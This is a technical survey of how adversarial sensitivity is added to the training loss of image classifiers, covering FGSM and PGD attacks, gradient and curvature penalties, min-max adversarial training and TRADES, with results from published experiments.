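# Adding adversarial sensitivity to the training loss of image classifiers, and what happens to the properties the loss leaves out

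## What the training loss measures and what adversarial sensitivity is

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss, which is low when the right labels get high probabilities. A classifier trained this way can be very accurate on new pictures of the same kind and still fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Adversarial sensitivity is how much the classifier's loss or output can change when the picture changes by no more than a stated small amount. One way to reduce this sensitivity is to measure it during training and add it to the loss as a penalty.

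### Training for label error

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network combines these with its own adjustable numbers, the parameters (θ), through many layers of arithmetic, and produces one score per label. A final function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

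Training also needs a single number for how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image x with true label y is

L(θ, x, y) = −log(probability of y).

A probability of 0.9 for the true label gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The online lesson *Training a softmax classifier* points out that the only way to make this loss small is to make the true label's probability large.

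Gradient descent adjusts the parameters. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training computes this list for a small batch of images, moves every parameter a short way against its slope, and repeats with the next batch, many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. The same pass can also compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which everything below depends on.

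Four public collections of labelled images recur throughout the research.

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in greyscale, 784 pixels each, with 60,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, 10,000 of them set aside for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has as many images of the same size but 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class where CIFAR-10 has 5,000.
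- ImageNet, the source of the annual recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe, has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. For most of the history of image classification datasets, it was the only score researchers compared.

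### Small changes that produce wrong labels

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. The altered images are called adversarial examples, and the changes are called adversarial perturbations. In an example from Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% probability. Adding a faint pattern changes the label to "airliner", with 99% probability.

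Such patterns look like noise, but random noise does far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy on MNIST digits to 0% with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. Many of the perturbations computed for one network also fooled others, including some trained on entirely different images.

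Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes for an MIT course, that adversarial sensitivity is unsurprising. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over images drawn from some source. The images an attacker would build are not drawn from that source, so the average does not measure how the classifier handles them. Developers expected low sensitivity without including it in the objective. The same reasoning supports adding a second term to the loss.

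### Norms and the perturbation budget

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can train or test for it. Write the perturbation as δ, a list with one entry for each pixel value. A norm is a rule for giving such a list a single size, and two norms dominate the field:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²).

The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel value may change by up to ε at the same time. Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the others.

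Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers write this budget as ε = 8 and others as ε = 0.031. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, fixes the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for both CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move one colour value in a CIFAR image by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. A perturbation that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

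Researchers choose these limits so that the true label stays the same. The limits can be much larger for MNIST, typically 0.3, because each pixel is close to either ink or blank paper. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so a claim of robustness at ε = 0.7 cannot be right.

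A norm also only roughly measures how noticeable a change is to people. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by a lot but leaves its content the same. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Attacks as gradient ascent on the image

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to lower its loss on a fixed set of images, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attack uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the image, and changes the image to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed.

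The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Each pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, it would rise by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the largest increase any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit could produce.

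That sum is why tiny changes can have large effects. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear score over n inputs whose coefficients have average size m. Moving each input by ε in its worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96m, the same as moving a single input with a coefficient of size m by 96 times its whole range. If the changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel. With coefficients of equal size, the typical shift then grows only with the square root of n, so it is about 55 times smaller in this example. Deep networks are not linear, but many of their components behave almost linearly, and the one-step attack works on them in practice. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of that type misclassify about 1%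 of ordinary digits.

FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original image, and the loss can bend before the step is complete. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures again after each one. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value at the current point.
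3. Move every value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if any value has moved more than ε from where it was in the original image, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. For CIFAR-10, the budget was 8 levels and the step size was 2 levels, with 7 steps during training and 20 in the hardest test. If the red value of 120 from the earlier example has reached 127 and the next step would raise it to 129, the projection sets it to 128. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

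PGD can still stop at a point where the loss is only locally highest. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they grant that isolated points with much higher loss could exist that gradient methods don't find.

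### Robust accuracy

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the strict one.

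The attack determines how loose the bound is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. With the same budget for each attack, the network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. Many researchers now report robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

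The strict figure can never exceed clean accuracy, since an unchanged image is always within the budget. It can be much lower than clean accuracy for a standard model, which is trained only to reduce label error. For example, an MNIST network with 99.2% clean accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

### A loss with two parts

To make training act on sensitivity, developers add a term for it:

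total loss = label error + β × sensitivity.

The label error is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The weight β sets how much a unit of sensitivity counts relative to a unit of label error, and setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) compare their method with earlier ones and distinguish three ways to measure sensitivity.

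The sensitivity term can be the size of ∇ₓL, the gradient that FGSM uses. This gradient penalty requires some extra differentiation but no search for a perturbation. Like FGSM, it relies on the slope of the loss at the image itself, so it can miss changes in slope that are farther away but still within the perturbation budget.

**Loss at the worst perturbation found.** Here an attack runs during training, and the term is the cross-entropy at the altered image, L(θ, x + δ, y). Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form, with FGSM as the attack and equal weight on the clean and altered images (β = 1). The even split was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try others. Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean image's term and minimised only the loss at the perturbation that PGD found, which corresponds to the limit as β goes to infinity.

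The term can also measure how much the output changes, by comparing the probabilities for the original image with those for the altered one and ignoring the true label. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this. It searches for the perturbation that changes the output most. They write the weight β in the formula above as 1/λ.

The choice between measuring the loss at the altered image and measuring the change in output matters most for images that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.1 and no perturbation within the budget changes any of the probabilities. A term built on the change in output is zero, but a term built on the loss at the altered image is still 2.3, because it counts the label error a second time as sensitivity. A β of 1 in one method is therefore not the same setting as a β of 1 in another.

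Whichever term developers choose, whether it was worth adding depends on whether it reduces the classifier's real sensitivity and on what gets worse in exchange. The term can fall without a real reduction if the slope or the search no longer reveals perturbations that still exist. Robust classifiers are known to be less accurate on ordinary images, and *VanillaBench* (2026), which compared them with standard classifiers, found the gap still substantial. It is less obvious what happens to properties that neither part of the loss refers to, such as how well the classifier's probabilities match its actual rate of error.

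## Penalising the slope of the loss

Training with a gradient penalty takes less compute than adversarial training because it does not require searching for a perturbation. Reported robustness ranges from none to about nine tenths of what adversarial training achieves.

### From the worst perturbation to a penalty

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order (straight-line) estimate of the loss is

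L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM perturbation makes this sum as large as possible, because each pixel value then contributes ε|gᵢ|. The loss rises by about

ε Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute slopes. The penalty needs only the size of this rise.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits Σ gᵢδᵢ to ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂. The sum reaches that limit when δ points along g, so a perturbation of length ε in that direction raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. The norm that measures the gradient is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

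The choice of norm matters with so many inputs. Suppose one image has 3,072 slopes of size 0.01 and another has a single slope of 0.55 and zeros elsewhere. Both gradients have an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55, but their ℓ1 norms are 30.7 and 0.55. An ℓ∞ attack can therefore raise the loss about 55 times as much on the first image, but an ℓ2 penalty would treat the two images alike.

With the matching norm, the training loss for an ℓ∞ budget is

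L(θ, x, y) + β · ε‖g‖₁.

At β = 1, this is the first-order estimate of the loss at the worst perturbation.

Some researchers penalise the squared norm of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive this form by replacing the hard limit on the perturbation with a term, subtracted from the attacker's objective, that grows with the square of the perturbation's size. Ignoring curvature, a perturbation of size t raises the loss by at most t‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the subtracted term is t²/(2c) for some constant c. The difference is greatest at t = c‖g‖, where it equals c‖g‖²/2. Compared with the plain norm, the squared norm puts more weight on images with steep slopes and very little on images with shallow ones.

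### A linear example

Suppose a two-label classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, and each weight has absolute value 0.01. The margin m is the score, with its sign chosen so that m is positive when the classifier predicts the right label. The cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose also that an image has m = 2 and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

- The clean loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127.
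- The worst perturbation lowers the margin by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96.
- At m = 2, the loss rises by 0.119 per unit of lost margin, so the first-order estimate is 0.127 + 0.119 × 0.96 = 0.242.
- The true loss at the lower margin of 1.04 is 0.304.

The estimate misses about a third of the rise. The score is linear, but the logistic loss curves upwards, and its slope grows from 0.119 to 0.262 as the margin shrinks. Including the second derivative at the original image raises the estimate to 0.291. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the same classifier would lose only 0.28 of its margin, and the straight-line estimate would be much closer.

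A classifier can also lower its gradient penalty by becoming more confident, without any perturbation becoming less effective at changing the label. Suppose training doubles every weight and the bias in the example. The margin becomes 4, the worst perturbation now lowers it by 1.93, and the attacker still needs a budget of about 17/255 to change the label. But the logistic loss is much flatter at m = 4, so ε‖g‖₁ falls from 0.115 to 0.035. The true rise in the loss also falls, but by less, from 0.177 to 0.100.

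Finlay and Oberman give a condition that includes what a small slope leaves out. They use a loss for which any value below a threshold ℓ₀ guarantees the right label. No perturbation within ε can then change the label if

(ℓ₀ − L(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖ ≥ ε,

where ‖g‖ is the dual norm and ω(ε) is the largest error of the first-order estimate within the budget. A small gradient is only one of the requirements. The clean loss must also lie well below the threshold, and the loss must stay close to its straight-line estimate. For real networks, ω can only be estimated, so the condition is a guide and does not amount to a proof of robustness.

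Training can also penalise the slopes of the network's outputs instead of the slope of the loss. These slopes form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per label and one column per pixel value. If the outputs are the scores before softmax, doubling the weights doubles the Jacobian, so the network can't lower the penalty by becoming more confident. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the ℓ2 length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the most that any single output can change per unit of ℓ2 perturbation, to first order. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this penalty improved robustness and accuracy on new images. It outperformed three older Jacobian penalties, even when it was updated only once every several training steps to save time.

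### Differentiating a gradient

Training needs the slope of the penalty with respect to the parameters, and the penalty is itself made of slopes. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute L.
2. Run backpropagation as far as the pixels to get g.
3. Add β · ε‖g‖₁ to L.
4. Run backpropagation from this total to the parameters, through the operations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.

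Researchers call this double backpropagation. For a parameter θⱼ, the penalty's slope is βε times Σ sign(gᵢ) · ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂θⱼ, a sum of second derivatives. For one CIFAR-10 image and a network with ten million parameters, a full table of those derivatives would have about 30 billion entries. Backpropagation computes the sums without building the table.

According to Finlay and Oberman, Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique in 1991 to make networks more accurate on new data. Several groups later applied it to adversarial perturbations, among them Ross and Doshi-Velez, who proposed a squared ℓ2 penalty in 2017.

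Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured training time on a large ImageNet network. For each batch, ordinary training took two passes through the network and 0.75 seconds, the gradient penalty took five passes and 1.85 seconds, and adversarial training with three PGD steps took eight passes and 2.94 seconds. The penalty therefore took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training, and 63% as long as this short form of adversarial training. Each further PGD step adds two passes, so the penalty would save more time compared with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used.

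Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation altogether. They compute the direction d in which the loss rises fastest, hold it fixed, and take a short step of length h along it. Their estimate of the squared slope is

((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)².

Estimating the slope from the loss at two nearby points requires only ordinary backpropagation, which was about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Because the points are a finite distance apart, the estimate also includes some of the curvature between them, so training reduces that too. An ImageNet network took 33 hours to train with the penalty on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without it.

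### Conflicting results

Zhang and colleagues re-implemented the Ross and Doshi-Velez penalty on CIFAR-10 to compare it with TRADES. The network reached 95.34% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031. On its own, this result suggests that gradient penalties give no protection against a strong attack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report nearly the opposite on ImageNet. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern type of image network, with a loss of 0.8 times the cross-entropy plus 1.2 times ε‖g‖₁, which corresponds to β = 1.5. (They also divide ε by 0.225, because the network receives pixel values rescaled by that factor.) The network's robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for the same network under adversarial training with three PGD steps, the best recipe then known for ImageNet. Clean accuracy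 was 77.8% with the penalty and 77.2% with adversarial training, down from 84.2% for the standard model. The gap in robust accuracy narrowed to 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

They attribute the earlier failures to the activation function, the simple non-linear function that a network applies to each value between layers. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which gives it a sharp corner at zero. GeLU and SiLU have similar shapes without the corner. To test the difference, they swapped the activation in a ResNet-50, an older type of network, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained copies with each method for 50 epochs (passes through the training set).

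| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with adversarial training. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the pixels, so their slopes are constant within each piece and jump at the boundaries. Double backpropagation computes how the slopes vary inside the current piece but does not account for the jumps, so a training step based on its result may not reduce the penalty.

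However, corners in the activation cannot be the whole explanation, because Finlay and Oberman had already trained ReLU networks successfully on CIFAR-10. Their strongest squared ℓ1 penalty gave 91.0% clean accuracy and 41.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 1.1% robust accuracy for the standard model. Adversarial training gave 83.7% and 54.0%, and took more than twice as long. They call the penalty competitive with adversarial training, which fits the gap of under 2 points at 2/255 better than the gap of nearly 13 points at 8/255. They tested 1,000 images with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, but their work predates AutoAttack. Their finite step may also have helped, because it compares the loss at two separate points and so can detect a crease between them.

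The 0% that Zhang and colleagues found also looks unlike the ReLU failure in the table, where a strong penalty ruined clean accuracy. Their network's clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of their standard model with the same architecture, which reached 95.29%. In the experiments where a gradient penalty made networks substantially more robust, it also lowered clean accuracy by several points. The most likely explanation is that their penalty was too weak to have much effect. They do not state its weight, and they kept the batch size and learning rate (the size of each parameter update) that they had chosen for TRADES. Their result is therefore poor evidence about what a well-tuned gradient penalty can do.

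The penalty is hard to tune. A standard Swin Transformer has an average ‖g‖₁ of about 3,900, and an adversarially trained one about 37. A penalty that must cut the norm a hundredfold dominates the loss at the start. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the penalty's weight gradually over five epochs, began with a very low learning rate, and used an Adam-family optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter. With a non-adaptive optimiser or a higher starting rate, performance collapsed even on smooth networks.

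Their own CIFAR-10 result is less persuasive than the ImageNet one. The penalty gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 69.8% and 42.1%. But a clean accuracy of 69.8% is low for adversarial training, since the larger network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3%. The small gap in robust accuracy may partly reflect a weak baseline.

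Smoother activations are not always better. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends and found that adversarial training worked best when its largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. GeLU's is about 0.8 and SiLU's about 0.5, so by this measure both bend too gently. The best range may be different for gradient penalties, which depend far more on smoothness.

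The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. In robust networks, large gradients lie along the edges of objects, while in standard networks they lie mostly in flat regions of the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradients of its scores with the image's edges, without penalising their size. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, about 60% of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training.

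### Curvature and local linearity

The gap that remains on ImageNet arises because the penalty flattens the loss at the original images, where training measures it, but less so a short distance away. At the original images, the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin Transformers have gradients with the same average ℓ2 norm, 0.31, and losses with nearly the same curvature. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved the images step by step towards the perturbed versions that an attack had found, the slope and curvature rose faster in the penalised network, and its loss, which had started lower, ended higher.

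For standard models, the slope at the image is an even poorer guide. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4/255. It labelled 38.0% of images correctly after the single step of FGSM, but only 0.2% after 20 steps of PGD. After they trained it further on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The loss had become nearly linear around each image, so one step did almost as much damage as 20.

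Their analysis adds a second-order term to the expansion:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of pixel values. Let c be the rise in the loss that would change the label, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. Under this approximation, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that succeeds has a length of at least

c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³.

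The first part is the answer if the loss is linear, and the second gives how much curvature can reduce that answer. If two classifiers have the same loss and slope at an image, the one whose loss curves more can be easier to fool.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore penalise the curvature directly, in a method they call CURE. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, so they compare gradients at two nearby points instead:

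‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² / h².

CURE uses a z from directions in which the loss tends to curve most. Because h is a finite distance, the measure is also useful for ReLU networks, whose scores have no curvature within a flat piece. Against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. The paper describes these levels as comparable, though CURE is 4 to 7 points behind. Still, the standard models had 0%, so reducing curvature accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training.

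*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalises both the slope and the failure of the straight-line estimate. For each image, a short search finds the perturbation δ within the budget at which the estimate is furthest from the true loss. The training loss is then

L(x) + λ · |L(x + δ) − L(x) − Σ gᵢδᵢ| + μ · |Σ gᵢδᵢ|,

where λ and μ are separate weights. (This λ multiplies the penalty, unlike the λ in TRADES.) In the linear example above, the failure is 0.304 − 0.242 = 0.062 and the slope term is 0.115, and together they make up the true rise of 0.177. Training on both terms can therefore account for curvature that a pure gradient penalty misses. It brings back a search during training, but one that needs far fewer steps than adversarial training does.

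### A penalty without input gradients

All of these penalties require derivatives with respect to the image. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, show that a useful penalty doesn't need them. Their method first computes what each ReLU layer adds to its list of input values, z. This difference, σ(z) − z, is the size of each negative value and zero for the rest. They pass it through all the later layers with the ReLUs left out. The result, φ, has one number per label and approximates how strongly that layer's non-linearity can affect the final scores.

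The training loss then adds a term for each layer. Each term shifts the scores by φ times a random number between −1 and 1, and measures the cross-entropy between the shifted scores and the network's current prediction. A large φ can change the prediction, so training shrinks φ. One epoch takes as long as an epoch of adversarial training with about 2.8 PGD steps. Adversarial training with 40 steps takes nearly nine times as long.

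Running the same construction backwards through the layers gives directions in the space of images, and these contain much of what makes a perturbation work. The MNIST network has seven such directions out of 784. In one experiment, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of test digits. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions, only 9.2% still succeeded. When they removed the part along seven random directions instead, 25.4% still succeeded.

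The experiments tested the training method only on MNIST, mainly with attack budgets set as a share of the image's ℓ2 length. At a budget of 2%, the method's robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 98.97%, compared with 99.02% for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps and 98.96% with three. But the standard model still had 98.63% at that budget, so there was very little robustness to gain. At 15%, the new method's 60.3% was far better than the standard model's 17.5%, but adversarial training reached 76.0% with 40 steps and 72.5% with three. Under ℓ∞ budgets, which none of the networks had been trained for, adversarial training did better at every size tested. At 0.15, its robust accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 12.6% for the new method.

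Johnson and Rim expected the method to weaken as the perturbation budget grows. Their directions describe the network only near the original image, where mostly the same ReLUs stay active, and a larger perturbation can leave that region. PGD recomputes the slope after every step, so it can keep raising the loss outside the region.

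## Penalising the loss at a perturbation found by search

A gradient penalty uses the slope at the original image to estimate how far a perturbation could raise the loss. Adversarial training instead uses an attack to search for a perturbation and measures the loss at the altered image, so the measurement includes the effect of any curvature between the two images. The drawback is that training must repeat the search for every batch, because each parameter update changes which perturbations work.

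Researchers have built three main losses this way. They differ in whether they include a separate term for the clean image, and in whether the penalty compares the output for the altered image with the true label or with the output for the clean image.

### Mixing clean images with FGSM images

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their search was too slow to run throughout training. FGSM needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to define the loss

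α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y),

with α = 0.5 in all their experiments. Doubling this gives the two-part loss with β = 1. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Make an FGSM image from each clean image, using the current parameters.
2. Compute the cross-entropy for the clean and the altered image, both with the true label, and average the two.
3. Update the parameters to lower this average, holding the perturbation fixed.

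Step 3 holds the perturbation fixed, so the update doesn't account for how the attack will change with the new parameters. The sign function makes this unavoidable because its derivative is zero wherever it is defined. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations with useful derivatives, such as the gradient multiplied by a constant, but these improved the network less.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the 89.4% comes from an earlier experiment with the same kind of network, which may not have been the same size. Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84% for a network with 240 units per layer, which is ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits. A network with 1,600 units per layer had a clean error of 1.14% without the added term and an average of 0.782% over five runs with it.

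Random noise did not give the same protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, and these still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. With noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, the error rate was 90.4%. The improvement therefore came from searching for a harmful direction. It was also incomplete, since the adversarially trained network's remaining errors had an average confidence of 81.4%.

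The 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that a mixture built with FGSM gave no defence against PGD, so they used PGD in the mixture when they compared it with their own method. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call this failure of single-step training catastrophic overfitting.

### Training only on the worst image found

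Mądry and colleagues started from the property they wanted, a low loss under every perturbation within the budget, and wrote it directly as the objective:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget ε.

This is called the min-max loss because it combines an inner maximisation, which is an attack, with an outer minimisation, which is ordinary training. The clean image has no separate term but still counts indirectly, because δ = 0 is always within the budget, so the clean loss can't exceed the maximum.

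Each training step runs PGD from a random start, computes the cross-entropy at the final image, and updates the parameters to lower it, again holding the perturbation fixed. Attackers often restart PGD several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting during training, because every image gets a new random start each time it appears.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed. Suppose δ* is the worst perturbation for the current parameters. A small change in the parameters may move the worst perturbation slightly, but the loss is already at its maximum there, so to first order the move makes no difference. The maximum loss therefore has the same slope as the loss with δ* held fixed. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so for real networks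 the argument motivates the method but does not prove that it works. As supporting evidence, the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily during training.

If the true maximum of the loss over the allowed perturbations of an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half of the probability under all of them, so no attack within the budget can change the prediction. But PGD gives only a lower bound on this maximum, so even a small training loss does not guarantee robustness.

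The network trained on MNIST with 40 PGD steps and ε = 0.3 had 98.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM (up from 6.4% for the standard network), 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

The method needs larger networks than ordinary training does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side can be much more complicated than one that only separates the images. More recent evidence fits this explanation. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust models of each of several architectures, using six training methods. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 8,979 were misclassified by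 all 60 models of the small MobileNet-V2, and 1,559 by all 60 models of the much larger WRN-34-10.

### Splitting robust error in two

The min-max loss gives no way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang and colleagues looked for a loss that allows this choice, and began by splitting the error into parts.

Every test image falls into one of three groups. The classifier may label it wrongly as it stands. It may label it correctly, but change its prediction under some perturbation within the budget. Or it may label it correctly under all of them. Call the share of images in the first group the natural error, which is one minus clean accuracy, and the share in the second the boundary error, because these images lie within ε of the classifier's decision boundary. Robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, counts both groups. No image belongs to both, so

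robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Training with the usual cross-entropy loss can lower natural error. Boundary error is harder to turn into a loss. Zhang and colleagues do so in two steps, which they work out for two labels. In that case the classifier has a single score f(x), and the sign of f(x) is its prediction.

The first step is to drop the condition that the prediction is correct. The share of images whose prediction can change, whether it was right or wrong to begin with, is at least as large as the boundary error. Measuring this share doesn't require the label, because comparing f(x) with f(x′) is enough to tell whether a prediction can change. The product f(x)f(x′) is negative when their signs differ.

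The second step replaces this yes-or-no test with something that has a usable slope. Let φ be a smooth function that is at least 1 for every negative input, such as log₂(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Then

boundary error ≤ average of max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ),

where the maximum is over all x′ within the budget. Dividing by a positive λ never changes the sign of the product, so the bound holds for every λ. This is how an adjustable weight enters the method.

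Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this kind holds for all data distributions. They also tested the bound on MNIST, with a classifier trained to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart. They describe the difference between the two sides of their full inequality as very small, at about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. But the robust error was also about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the actual error.

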